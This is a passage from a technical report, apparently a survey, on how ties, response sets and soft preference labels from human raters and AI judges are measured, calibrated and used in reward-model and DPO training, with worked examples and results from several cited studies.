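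### What the model assumes about human raters

For human raters, the model uses a confusion matrix, a table showing, for each verdict a rater might privately reach, how often they report A, tie or B. The model assumes that a rater's table is the same for every pair, and it starts from the expectation that raters mostly report their private verdict. The researchers justify this expectation by noting that annotators have usually passed some training or screening.

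Estimates of tie mass depend heavily on the expectation that raters' reports are mostly correct. Suppose half the raters are undecided about a pair, but two in five of those name a winner anyway because they think a tie looks lazy. The data then show 30% ties, just as they would if only 30% of raters were undecided and all of them said so. Comparing raters across many pairs may reveal that one of them avoids ties, but if they all avoid ties to a similar degree, the model will probably treat their reports as correct and set the tie mass too low. Although the proof shows that forced choices are insufficient for measuring tie mass, it doesn't show that adding a tie option is sufficient.

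### Tests on simulated and real ratings

Zhang, Meng and colleagues first tested the model on 1,000 simulated pairs. A tie was the most likely verdict on about a fifth of them. Each pair had labels from an expert rater, a novice rater, an unbiased judge and a judge that strongly favoured the first position. In one version of the data the raters could call ties, and in the other the researchers turned every tie into a random vote for A or B. Without ties, the error in the estimated τ was about ten times as high, and the estimated tie probability was still about 0.1 too low after 1,000 pairs.

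This agrees with the proof, but the simulation is simpler than real disagreement. The researchers gave every pair one true verdict, the most probable of the three, and generated the human labels by adding errors to it, so the simulated raters disagreed only by mistake. The test shows that the model can find pairs for which "tie" is the correct answer, which is easier than estimating what share of raters are undecided.

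The model estimated the unbiased judge's β as 0.01, very close to the true value of zero. For the biased judge, it estimated 1.40 when the true value was 2.0. This 30% error is substantial, although the paper describes the recovery as accurate. When two responses are equally good and the judge picks a winner, a β of 2.0 means that it picks the first one 98% of the time, and a β of 1.40 means 94%. The model still predicted held-out data much better with the correction for bias than without it. Fixing β at zero lowered the average log-likelihood by 0.54, while ignoring the human raters' errors lowered it by only 0.03.

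For real data, the researchers used SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored the summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers averaged each rater's four scores for a summary, compared the averages for 1,000 pairs, and recorded a tie when they were equal. GPT-4o-mini judged the same pairs in both orders.

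Ties made up 14.7% of the human labels, with 15.9% for experts and 13.9% for crowdworkers. The paper takes the similar rates as a sign that both groups understood the tie option in the same way, but SummEval's raters never saw a tie option. A rater could give two summaries equal average scores by coincidence if they found one more coherent and the other more relevant, or if they noticed a difference too small for a five-point scale.

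The researchers then measured the model's uncertainty about each pair by its entropy, which is zero when one verdict is certain and 1.10 when all three are equally likely. The model's entropy had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the entropy of the eight human labels. Human entropy averaged 0.42 for the fifth of pairs with the lowest model entropy and 0.84 for the fifth with the highest, and nearly all of the increase came between the lowest fifth and the next. Some correlation was to be expected, because the model appears to have used those same human labels, together with GPT-4o-mini's, to calculate its uncertainty.

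A fairer test is to predict a rater's withheld labels on the test pairs. The table gives the percentage of those labels the model predicted correctly.

| Evidence used | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Other humans and GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini only | 59.5 | 39.2 |
| Other humans only | 43.7 | 68.9 |

Adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts helped greatly with the experts and hurt just as much with the crowdworkers. The two groups seem to have judged by different standards, but the statistical model assumes that each pair has a single distribution of verdicts, which all raters report with different errors. When groups differ this much, a pair may have different tie masses for experts and crowdworkers, and an estimate for the combined pool may not describe either group.

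### Response sets

A tie is one way to record that a rater could accept either verdict. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use a more general one, the response set, which contains every answer a rater considers reasonable. They use "rating indeterminacy" to describe items where more than one answer can be correct. For a comparison with two options, the possible sets are "A is better", "B is better" and both. The set contains reasonable verdicts, not acceptable responses. A rater may find Response A acceptable with or without an offer of soup and still think the only reasonable verdict is that the version with soup is better.

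Guerdan and colleagues describe a forced choice as the product of three steps. Raters first interpret the item, which determines the set of answers they would endorse after careful thought. They may then make an error, such as overlooking an answer that also applies. Finally, if the form allows only one answer, they have to select it from their set. In matrix form,

O = F(Eθ*),

where θ* is the distribution of response sets after careful thought (unrelated to the θ in *BayesJudge*), E describes the errors, F describes the forced selection, and O is the distribution of recorded choices.

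The silent friend example combines these steps. Suppose that after careful thought, 30% of raters would accept only A as the better response, 50% would accept either verdict, and 20% would accept only B. A fifth of those who would accept either verdict forget that restraint can be caring, so they accept only A. The rest of that group split evenly when they have to choose.

| Stage | Only A | Either | Only B |
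|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation, θ* | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| After errors, Eθ* | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Forced choice, O | 0.6 | not allowed | 0.4 |

If the undecided raters all picked A instead of splitting evenly, the forced choices would be 80–20, even though no rater's opinion of the responses had changed. Guerdan and colleagues call this kind of influence a forced-choice selection effect.

They prove that, even without errors, forced choices reveal the distribution of response sets only when the task is fully specified, meaning that every possible response set has its own answer option. For a comparison, this requires both a tie option and an instruction to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. Without the instruction, some raters will keep the tie option for responses that seem exactly equal, and others will use it whenever they hesitate.

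In their model, Guerdan and colleagues assume that raters with the same response set for an item do not differ in how likely they are to pick each answer from it, but they acknowledge that this may not hold. In the friend example, a cautious rater who accepts both verdicts might usually pick privacy, while a sociable rater who also accepts both might usually pick company.

### Choosing a judge by forced choices

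The selection effect distorts the results when a developer tests an AI judge against people. The usual test treats the majority of the human forced choices as the correct answer and counts how often the judge agrees. Suppose the human raters and the judge would all mark both "toxic" and "not toxic" as reasonable labels for a comment if they could. If people tend to pick "toxic" when forced to choose and the judge tends to pick "not toxic", the test records a disagreement even though they would have given the same answer without the forced choice. Another judge may score better because it picks the same label as people in such cases, even though it differs from them on which labels are reasonable for many comments.

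Guerdan and colleagues examined the size of this problem with nine commercial language models and 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. The models answered each item repeatedly, both as a forced choice and as a response set. The researchers then identified which model an evaluator would select as a judge under different measures of agreement, and tested how well it did jobs such as deciding which outputs to suppress or estimating how many had a given property. Judges selected by the standard forced-choice approach performed as much as 31% worse than judges selected by response sets. In an example from the guide to the study's published code, the best judge, o3-mini, ranked fourth under the forced-choice approach.

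The 31% is a maximum, and it depends on an assumption about which answers people would have accepted. The existing datasets contained only forced choices from humans, so the researchers simulated human response sets by varying one number, the chance that a rater who picked the negative answer (such as "not toxic") would also have accepted the positive one. They based its range on the models' own behaviour, which gave estimates from 0.1 to 0.53 across models for fluency of summaries. When the assumed chance for humans was below about 0.2 or 0.3, the best of the measures that compare whole distributions of forced choices did nearly as well as response sets. The large losses therefore apply to tasks where many people would have accepted another answer, and the study doesn't establish how common those tasks are.

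Most of the tasks also involved rating a single text, so the figures may not carry over to preference comparisons. The mechanism should still apply, because a judge and human raters can also resolve "either" differently when they compare responses. A developer who picks a judge by its agreement with forced human choices, and then uses it to label training data, would also be selecting for how the judge chooses when either response is acceptable.

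Existing forced-choice data can still be useful. According to the code guide, about 100 items with both forced-choice and response-set ratings from people are enough to estimate how raters turn response sets into single choices, and so to reconstruct the missing sets reasonably well for the other items.

### Evasion and arbitrary choices

One reasonable argument against offering a tie is that it lets raters avoid the effort of choosing a winner. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left ties out of HelpSteer2-Preference for this reason, and their raters did often prefer one of two responses they had scored as equally helpful. Forced choices can also reveal faint preferences. If 100 raters all lean slightly towards A but would call a tie if they could, a tie option would produce 100 ties, whereas forced choices would show a clear majority for A. In a large group, random choices by raters with no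 preference would mostly cancel out, leaving the faint preferences visible.

Undecided raters' choices cancel out only if they choose at random. If most of them pick the first response, or the longer one, their choices add up to a false preference. Forcing a choice then produces arbitrary labels that look the same as considered judgments. Guerdan and colleagues' guide gives a similar reply to the worry that raters would always select several answers. It adds that response sets may reduce the effort for simple questions, because raters no longer have to agonise over a single choice, though they may take longer when there are many options.

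Which effect is larger depends on the dataset, but a developer can test for it. The form can offer a tie, then ask raters who choose it which response they would pick if they had to, with the order of the responses randomised across raters. Suppose 50 of 100 raters call a tie. If 40 of those 50 then pick A, whether it comes first or second, the tie option was hiding a difference, though possibly a superficial one such as length. If their picks depend on the order instead, or split about evenly, the forced choices were arbitrary. A result of 30 to 20 would be hard to interpret, because fifty coin tosses often come out that uneven.

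This method keeps everything a forced choice would have recorded, since the developer can add the follow-up answers to the original votes. It also shows how raters resolve ties, which Guerdan and colleagues need their hundred paired ratings to estimate. The main drawback is that some raters must answer a second question. The method also doesn't fully correct for personal habits, because a rater who never calls a tie, like at least one of the specialists in Chinese painting, will never see the follow-up question. A tie mass therefore depends on the raters and their instructions as well as on the pair.

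### What a tie leaves unsaid

A tie shows that a rater did not name a winner, but not why. In *BayesJudge*, the label T stands for a tie, ambiguity or effective equivalence, and the model does not separate them. A response set containing both verdicts has the same limitation, since a rater might accept both because the two replies about the silent friend seem equally caring, or because the prompt doesn't say whether she is ill. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024), distinguishes ambiguity, where the instruction gives too little context, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. A single tie option also combines these two cases.

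Christiano and colleagues avoided part of this problem by letting raters mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare. A developer could go further and let raters select from several reasons for not choosing.

| Answer option | What it would add to a plain tie |
|---|---|
| "They are equally good" | The rater sees no difference that matters |
| "Each is better in a different way" | The rater sees differences but can't or won't rank them |
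| "The instructions don't settle it" | The principle may need rewriting |
| "It depends on something I don't know" | The prompt lacks a fact, which the rater could name |
| "I'm not able to judge this" | The pair may need a rater with other skills |

Counting the last option as half a vote for each response would be misleading, because someone who picks it has not said that the comparison is open. The options also don't measure how good the responses are. Two poor responses can be tied just as two excellent ones can, so a developer who cares about quality would need to ask about it separately.

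Offering more options also has drawbacks. Raters don't always know why they hesitate, and two people with the same doubt may describe it differently. Splitting the ties five ways also leaves very few answers in each category unless many people rate the pair. With ten raters and a tie mass of 0.3, there would be only three ties to divide among the five reasons.

An AI judge can fill in the same form cheaply, but its reason may be no more reliable than its verdict. A developer can check some reasons by changing the prompt. If the judge answers "it depends on whether the friend is ill" but still calls a tie after the developer adds to the prompt that she is, either the reason was wrong or something else also kept the comparison undecided.

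## Do a judge's graded labels track real disagreement or the judge's own error?

A developer can check a judge's probability labels against a known right answer for each pair, or against the votes of a large group of people. The two checks can rank the same judges in opposite orders. The usual measure of calibration uses the first check, so it assumes that every comparison has a right answer.

### Two standards of calibration

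Calibration against right answers means that a judge's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Researchers usually measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group the judge's verdicts by confidence, meaning the probability the judge gives to the response it favours. For each group b, they find the gap between average confidence and accuracy. They then average the gaps, weighting each by its number of pairs n_b out of a total of N:

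ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

If a judge is 90% confident about 100 pairs and picks the right response in 75 of them, its ECE is 0.15.

Calibration against human votes is defined separately for each pair. Let π be the share of people who prefer the first response, and p the judge's label. The judge is calibrated on that pair if p = π, and its error is |p − π|. If people split 75–25 and the judge's label is 0.6, its error is 0.15. Measuring this error requires many votes on the same pair, which few datasets have.

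A judge that can't tell which answer is right can still have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero if its labels match how often it is right. But if every rater picks the right answer, a label of 0.6 differs from the human vote share by 0.4 when the judge favors the right answer and by 0.6 when it favors the wrong one.

### Why a perfect forecast of human votes can look miscalibrated

Baan et al. (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that expected calibration error (ECE) is the wrong measure when people disagree about the labels.

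1. On some items, careful people give different labels, so the item has a distribution of human labels instead of one true label.
2. A classifier that predicts this distribution exactly for every item should count as perfectly calibrated.
3. Researchers commonly compute accuracy against the majority label. The perfect classifier always favours the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%.
4. Its confidence equals the majority's share of the votes, which is below 100% wherever people disagree.
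5. So the perfect classifier has an ECE above zero, and ECE is a bad measure of calibration for these items.

For example, if 60 of 100 raters prefer A in every pair, a perfect classifier labels every pair 0.6, which gives it an accuracy of 1 and an ECE of 0.4. It could reach an ECE of zero only by labelling every pair 1, which would hide the raters' disagreement.

Baan and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels for each item. In the part they used, raters read a short context and decided whether a statement about it was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The dataset's creators chose items on which at most three of five earlier raters had agreed, so people disagree about them unusually often. Baan and colleagues compared the exact vote shares with the predictions of RoBERTa, a small language model trained for the task. They also tried temperature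 scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number, and chose the number that gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE).

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Exact vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE against the majority label | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average distance from the human vote shares | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The exact human vote shares score worst on expected calibration error (ECE). Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's ECE but only about 15% of its distance from the human votes. It left fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that were almost exactly right.

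Steps 3 to 5 are mostly arithmetic, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first two premises. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) in effect start from the opposite assumption, that votes are noisy evidence about one true label. They call vote shares "underconfident" because the majority is right at a higher rate than its share of the votes. In 39 datasets with human annotators, the average expected calibration error (ECE) of the vote shares was about 0.12.

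The choice of assumption can greatly change the label for a close vote. Suppose one of two responses, A and B, is really better, and each of 100 raters independently picks the better one with probability 0.6. A 60–40 vote for A then makes it more than 99.9% likely that A is better, so the right label is close to 1. If neither response is better, the same vote supports a label of 0.6.

Much also depends on the assumption that raters make independent mistakes. Singer and colleagues tested Dawid-Skene, a standard method that makes this assumption when estimating how reliable each rater is. It was usually overconfident, probably because raters often make the same mistakes.

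ChaosNLI doesn't fully support Baan and colleagues' first premise either. In one example, raters judged the statement that an elderly woman is sewing, given the context that she "crafts a design on a loom". They split 35–31–34 between correct, neither and incorrect. But people weave on a loom, so some of the disagreement may come from raters who didn't know this or who used "sewing" loosely. The instructions also told uncertain raters to choose the best category, so the vote shares include forced choices. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that separating real disagreement from noise is still an important challenge.

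### Right on average or right about each pair

Even when human votes are the right standard, a judge can match them on average without showing which pairs are undecided. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A in half of the pairs and 90% prefer A in the other half. One judge labels every pair 0.75. Another gives the close pairs lower labels than the rest, but its log-odds are four times as large as they should be.

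| | Nearly open pairs | Clear pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who prefer A | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Judge that always gives the average | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Exaggerating judge | 0.84 | 0.9998 |
| Exaggerating judge after temperature scaling | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The judge that always outputs 0.75 is perfectly calibrated against single votes, because 75% of all votes go to A. But its labels don't show which pairs are open, and adjusting the labels alone can't fix that. The exaggerating judge is badly calibrated but ranks the pairs correctly, so dividing its log-odds by four recovers the vote shares exactly. A developer should therefore check how well the labels rank pairs by how open they are before checking whether the labels are too extreme.

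Stricter definitions of calibration only partly help. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weak calibration, which checks the probability of one outcome at a time, from strong calibration, which checks the whole predicted distribution. When raters may call a tie, a judge can be weakly calibrated without being strongly calibrated. Suppose a judge predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for A, tie and B on half the pairs and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) on the other half. If ties make up 20% of votes in one half and 40% in the other, the average is 30%, so the judge can pass the weak test for ties although both of its tie predictions are wrong. A test of strong calibration would expose this error, but the judge that always predicts 0.75 would pass that test too.

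### How much recalibration recovers

Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, measured how much of the human label distribution a model can recover after training on majority labels alone. They studied classifiers of cyberbullying, not preference judges. Their main dataset has 9,553 Instagram comments, and five crowdworkers rated the severity of each one. All five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments.

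The researchers trained a classifier to predict the majority's choice of mild, moderate or severe. They then adjusted its probabilities in several ways and compared the results with the annotators' split. Their main measure was the Brier score, which is based on squared differences, so lower is better. They estimated that even a perfect model would score 0.069, because five votes are a small sample of what people think.

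| Method | Brier score | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels, no adjustment | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| More flexible adjustment, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Adjustment with 12 parameters, fitted to the annotators' splits | 0.144 | 67% |
| Retrained on the annotators' splits, then adjusted | 0.137 | 70% |

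Recalibration achieved most of the gain that retraining did. Temperature scaling alone recovered 63% of the possible improvement on a dataset about irony and 27% on one about abuse. Retraining raised these figures to 67% and 32%.

The size of the gain depends on whether the distance is squared. Squaring gives the most weight to the worst predictions, which temperature scaling is good at correcting. Temperature scaling reduced the classifier's unsquared distance from 0.318 to 0.263, or about 17%, which is close to the 15% that Baan and colleagues found.

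The improvement is also little evidence that the model can tell which individual comments divide people. The rank correlation between the distribution-trained model's confidence and the annotators' disagreement was only 0.12, and recalibration moved it to 0.14. When one comment divided people and another did not, the classifier was more uncertain about the divisive one about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The models had their worst Brier scores on unanimous comments and their best on comments that split three to two. A model that predicts a moderate split for almost every comment, like the judge that always outputs 0.75, would be expected to produce this pattern.

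Five votes per comment are a noisy measure of disagreement, so these figures probably understate how well the model tracks real disagreement. In a two-way comparison, a pair that divides the population evenly will produce a 4–1 or 5–0 vote 38% of the time, and a pair with an 80–20 split will produce a 3–2 vote 26% of the time. Still, the exaggerating judge in the example was a best case, and the results give no reason to think that an overconfident model's extreme numbers usually contain good information about how open a comparison is.

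### Separating disagreement from ignorance

A judge could give a label of 0.6 because it predicts that people are split or because it can't predict well how they would vote. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) proposes a way to separate the two cases. Lail, who works at the AI evaluation company Composo AI, wants to send human experts only the items whose labels the judge could learn from.

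The method treats the judge's forecast as if it were a certain number of votes already cast. This number, λ, represents how far to trust the judge. If the judge forecasts shares q, and the developer has also collected n real votes with counts c, the combined estimate is

m = (λq + c) / (λ + n).

Let p be the true distribution of votes in the whole pool of raters, y the next vote, and H entropy, which is highest for an even split. Then

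H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y; p).

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty about the next vote. E[H(p)] is the disagreement the developer expects to find among the raters, which Lail calls aleatoric. I(y; p) is how much the developer expects another vote to reveal about the true split. Lail calls this part epistemic, and it shrinks as votes come in.

The silent friend comparison shows how the same label can divide differently. In each row below, the combined estimate for Response A is 0.6.

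| Evidence | Total uncertainty | Expected disagreement | Ignorance of the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's forecast worth 5 votes, no real votes | 0.673 | 0.583 | 0.090 |
| Same forecast, plus 20 real votes split 12–8 | 0.673 | 0.653 | 0.020 |
| Judge's forecast worth 100 votes, no real votes | 0.673 | 0.668 | 0.005 |

The total is the same in all three cases, so a developer can't tell them apart from the label alone. The calculation depends on λ, which Lail estimates from the votes already collected and from clues such as how closely an item resembles labeled items.

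"Expected disagreement" here covers any spread in the votes, including spread caused by raters' mistakes. Lail notes that with only one vote per rater, it is impossible to distinguish differences between raters from inconsistency within each rater. The method can therefore show that a judge correctly expects a 60–40 vote, but not that the comparison has no settled answer.

#### A test with dice

Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice, because their probabilities are known exactly. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would turn out. Some descriptions gave no information about the die's bias and others gave nearly all of it. Up to ten actual rolls of each die served as the "votes". A die's true disagreement is the entropy of its probabilities, and the true error is the distance between the estimated and actual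 probabilities.

| | Rank correlation with true disagreement | Rank correlation with true error |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated disagreement | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Estimated ignorance | 0.08 | 0.66 |

Each estimate tracked its intended quantity and had little relation to the other quantity. But Lail gave the method an important advantage by specifying how informative each die's description was. A developer with a set of preference comparisons usually has no such information about what the judge knows.

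The judge's stated confidence was a very poor guide. Lail asked for it as a number from 0 to 100 and measured error on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Description of the die | Average error | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Says only that the die is weighted | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Indicates the direction of the bias | 0.34 or 0.41 (the paper gives both) | 59.1 |
| Gives nearly complete information | 0.007 | 14.8 |

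The judge reported the most confidence when it had no information about the die, perhaps because it treated the die as fair. Across all the dice, higher confidence went with slightly higher error. These results come from one model and one way of asking, and the judge may have applied "confidence" differently to different descriptions. Even so, a developer who used its confidence scores to choose items for human review would have done no better than choosing at random.

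#### A test with human votes

Lail then asked the same judge to predict how 100 raters had voted on each of 3,113 ChaosNLI items. Its average error was 0.458, about three times the 0.158 difference between two random halves of the human votes. Its average stated confidence was 90.3. Its confidence and the spread of its predictions were only weakly correlated with its errors, with rank correlations of −0.13 and 0.11.

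Lail gave each item between zero and ten human votes to imitate a partly labelled dataset. Lail then used several rules to choose 10% of the items to receive more votes, and measured how much error those votes removed.

| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest votes so far | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty in the judge's forecast | 8.2 |
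| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing items for new votes by estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty, which was no better than chance. But picking the items with the fewest votes did about as well as using estimated ignorance. The method gave the judge roughly the same weight on every item, equivalent to about five votes, so its ranking depended mostly on how many votes each item already had. The experiment therefore confirms that new votes help most on items with few existing votes, but it doesn't show that the method can find the items on which a judge is unusually ignorant.

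Lail's planned main comparison used a slightly different rule, and its advantage over total uncertainty was too small to be conclusive. Lail acknowledges these limits and says that a better test needs items that vary in how familiar they are to the judge, with many human labels for each, but that no public dataset has both.

### Do models hesitate where people disagree?

More recent models do show some sign of being uncertain about the same questions as people. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), Zheng, Lee and colleagues had three people with legal training read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answer 14 questions about each. Typically, the annotators chose which of two views of law the opinion reflected, such as natural law or legal positivism, but they could also answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". Pairs of annotators agreed on 69% of answers on average.

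Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, then answered the same questions. Every model chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often when the annotators had split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three gave different answers. Random error alone would not easily explain why all ten models show this pattern.

The models may instead have hesitated because the opinion barely discussed the question, which at least one annotator had also noticed. With only three possible answers, a three-way split must include one "Unknown/Hard to Say", and many of the two-to-one splits probably do too. To show that models recognise real differences of interpretation, the researchers would need to look separately at splits in which every annotator picked a side.

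Zheng and colleagues also found that models agreed least with people on the questions where people agreed least with one another. This is partly arithmetic, since if three annotators split two to one, no single answer can match more than two of them.

#### Predicting who disagrees

If disagreement came only from random slips, nobody could predict which rater would give which label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which teams could predict the distribution of labels for each item or the labels of individual raters. This third edition of LeWiDi ("learning with disagreements") used four datasets, covering paraphrase, irony, sarcasm and inference between sentences.

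Information about annotators proved useful. The model in *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) combined each text with details about the person labelling it, and came first on both tasks for two of the datasets. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) prompted large language models with examples to predict each annotator's labels. Adding up these predictions produced competitive estimates of the overall label distribution.

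These results suggest that part of the disagreement is systematic. They don't show that it is legitimate, because people can also differ systematically in how careless they are or how they misread the instructions. For preference labels, the DeMeVa approach suggests that a developer might estimate vote shares better by asking a judge to imitate several specific raters than by using the judge's uncertainty about a single verdict. That would require records of who gave each label.

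#### Preference pairs

Few studies test this directly on preference pairs, and their results are weaker. Wang, Zhang and Choi found at best a weak link between a judge's spread and the raters' spread. *BayesJudge* reports a stronger link, but it doesn't come from an independent test of the judge. Both studies used older judges, and newer ones might do better.

Thies and colleagues examined reward models on a popular benchmark and found that better calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with higher accuracy. This suggests that calibration measures something that accuracy misses, but it doesn't show that the pairs a reward model scores as close are the ones people disagree on. Testing that would require preference pairs with dozens of votes each, including obvious and contested comparisons, like the data Lail wants for judges.

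### The objection that votes are a poor standard

All of these tests assume that human votes are worth predicting. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question at different times often gave unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer only because someone had asked. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

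Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which people scored how harmful prompts were. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person scored nearly identical content twice, and in 20% of these the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded but equivalent requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

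They then examined 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases in which the content was identical. They classed 57% as non-attitudes, where the content gave no basis for a preference, and 32% as constructed preferences, which a person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, someone scoring a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model might find it balanced one day and evasive the next.

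These percentages cover only cases that were already inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all labels are non-attitudes. The researchers also assigned the classes partly by looking at the content, and some of the "non-attitudes" could come from careless use of the scoring scale. Most importantly for preference labels, the scores were for single items, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task.

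Annotators' inconsistency may not cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain part of this, because someone who scores almost everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. But if the effect is real, a vote share partly reflects how many inconsistent annotators are in the pool.

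#### The best reply

The strongest reply is that an unsettled rater can still give useful information. If a person picks A over B 75% of the time, they have a weak preference for A, which a soft label can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences. The reply even holds for some non-attitudes. If nobody has a view about a pair and everyone picks at random, the vote share will be close to 0.5, which is a sensible label for that pair.

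Vote shares can also be stable when individual raters would change their answers. Two random groups of 50 ChaosNLI raters usually gave similar distributions for the same item, so a judge's estimate of the group's vote shares can be right or wrong whether or not the members have settled opinions. Stable vote shares are enough for a developer who wants to predict how this group would vote.

A judge that predicts the vote share perfectly may only have learned the raters' bias, if something irrelevant such as length sways the undecided ones. A developer also can't tell from the vote share why a vote was close. In one group, 60% of raters might always choose A and 40% always choose B, while in another, every rater might choose A 60% of the time. Both groups produce a label of 0.6, but if each rater judges the pair twice, everyone in the first group repeats their choice and only 52% of those in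 the second group do.

Repeating questions can't reveal every problem with the votes. A rater who thinks "care" means offering company and one who thinks it means restraint may both answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues would treat their disagreement as a fault in the question, because the two raters are answering different questions. The developer then has to decide whether to rewrite the question or keep the split, since calibration measures can't determine which is right.

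### Observations that would favour each reading

A label near 0.6 could reflect a real split in preferences, or the comparison could have an answer that the judge has missed or is unsure of. A real split could come from people who firmly disagree or from people who have no settled view, and these two cases need separate predictions.

| What the developer does with pairs labelled near 0.6 | People firmly disagree | People have no settled view | The judge is in error |
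|---|---|---|---|
| Asks two new raters about each pair | They agree about half the time | They agree about half the time | They usually agree |
| Asks the same rater again later | The rater repeats the choice | The rater often changes it | The rater repeats the choice |
| Swaps the order of the responses | Human votes stay the same | Human votes may follow the order | Human votes stay the same, but the judge's label may change |
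| Uses a more capable judge | The label stays near the vote share | The label stays near 0.5 | The label moves towards the response that raters prefer |

A more capable judge gives the least reliable evidence of the four, because it may become more confident without becoming more accurate. Agreement between raters doesn't prove an answer is right either, since they can share a mistake, as with the message about the friend's exams.

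Asking two raters about each pair is probably the best place to start, because it needs far fewer votes than measuring each pair's vote share. Two raters will agree 52% of the time if every pair labelled 0.6 splits 60–40, and always if every pair has an answer that all raters can see. With 400 pairs, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish these possibilities. The agreement rate describes the 400 pairs as a group, so it can't identify which of them have no settled answer.

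A real set of pairs will usually include some that have an answer and some that don't. Suppose the two raters agree on 70% of pairs. If raters never make mistakes on pairs that have an answer, about 38% of the pairs have one. If each rater independently gets 10% of those pairs wrong, that share rises to 60%. The developer can estimate the rate of mistakes by including some pairs with obvious answers, but people probably make more mistakes on difficult pairs, so the true share of pairs with an answer could be higher still.

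## What training does with a soft label

A reward model that gives each response a single score can store a soft label only as the gap between two scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap shrinks to zero as the label approaches 0.5, and the scores don't record why the label was near 0.5.

### An even split looks like a tie

Suppose half the raters prefer Response A, about the silent friend, to Response B by three points because they value company, and the other half prefer B by three points because they value privacy. The first group would pick A 95% of the time and the second group 5% of the time. The average is 0.5, so the loss is lowest when A and B have equal scores. Two copies of Response A would also have equal scores, so a developer who looks only at the scores can't tell a pair that divides people from a pair with no difference.

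The gap then determines how the language model changes. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, the best language model under that penalty satisfies

π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp(d / β),

where π(A) is the probability that the trained model writes Response A, π_ref(A) is the same probability for the reference copy, and d is the score gap. A gap of zero leaves the ratio unchanged. If the reference copy wrote A three times as often as B, the trained model will too, whether the raters were indifferent or bitterly divided.

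A label close to 0.5 can still have a large effect when β is small. With β = 0.1, a common setting, a label of 0.6 multiplies the ratio by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and a label of 0.55 multiplies it by about 7. With β = 1, a label of 0.6 multiplies it by only 1.5. A reward model can therefore reproduce a 60–40 split exactly while the language model trained on it almost always takes the majority's side. Training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, but it moves toward it.

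### Three losses and a label of 0.55

DPO trains the language model directly, so the gap comes from the language model's own probabilities:

d = β log [π(A) π_ref(B) / (π_ref(A) π(B))].

Let ρ = σ(d) be the probability of preferring A that this gap implies. Each training step raises the probability of A and lowers that of B in proportion to a factor w, or does the reverse if w is negative. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* compares w for three losses.

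- DPO uses a hard label for A, so w = 1 − ρ. The push stops only when ρ reaches 1.
- Conservative DPO uses the ordinary soft-label loss, so w = p − ρ. The push stops when ρ equals the label p.
- Geometric DPO (GDPO), which the paper introduces, has w = (2p − 1)(1 − ρ′), where ρ′ = σ((2p − 1)d).

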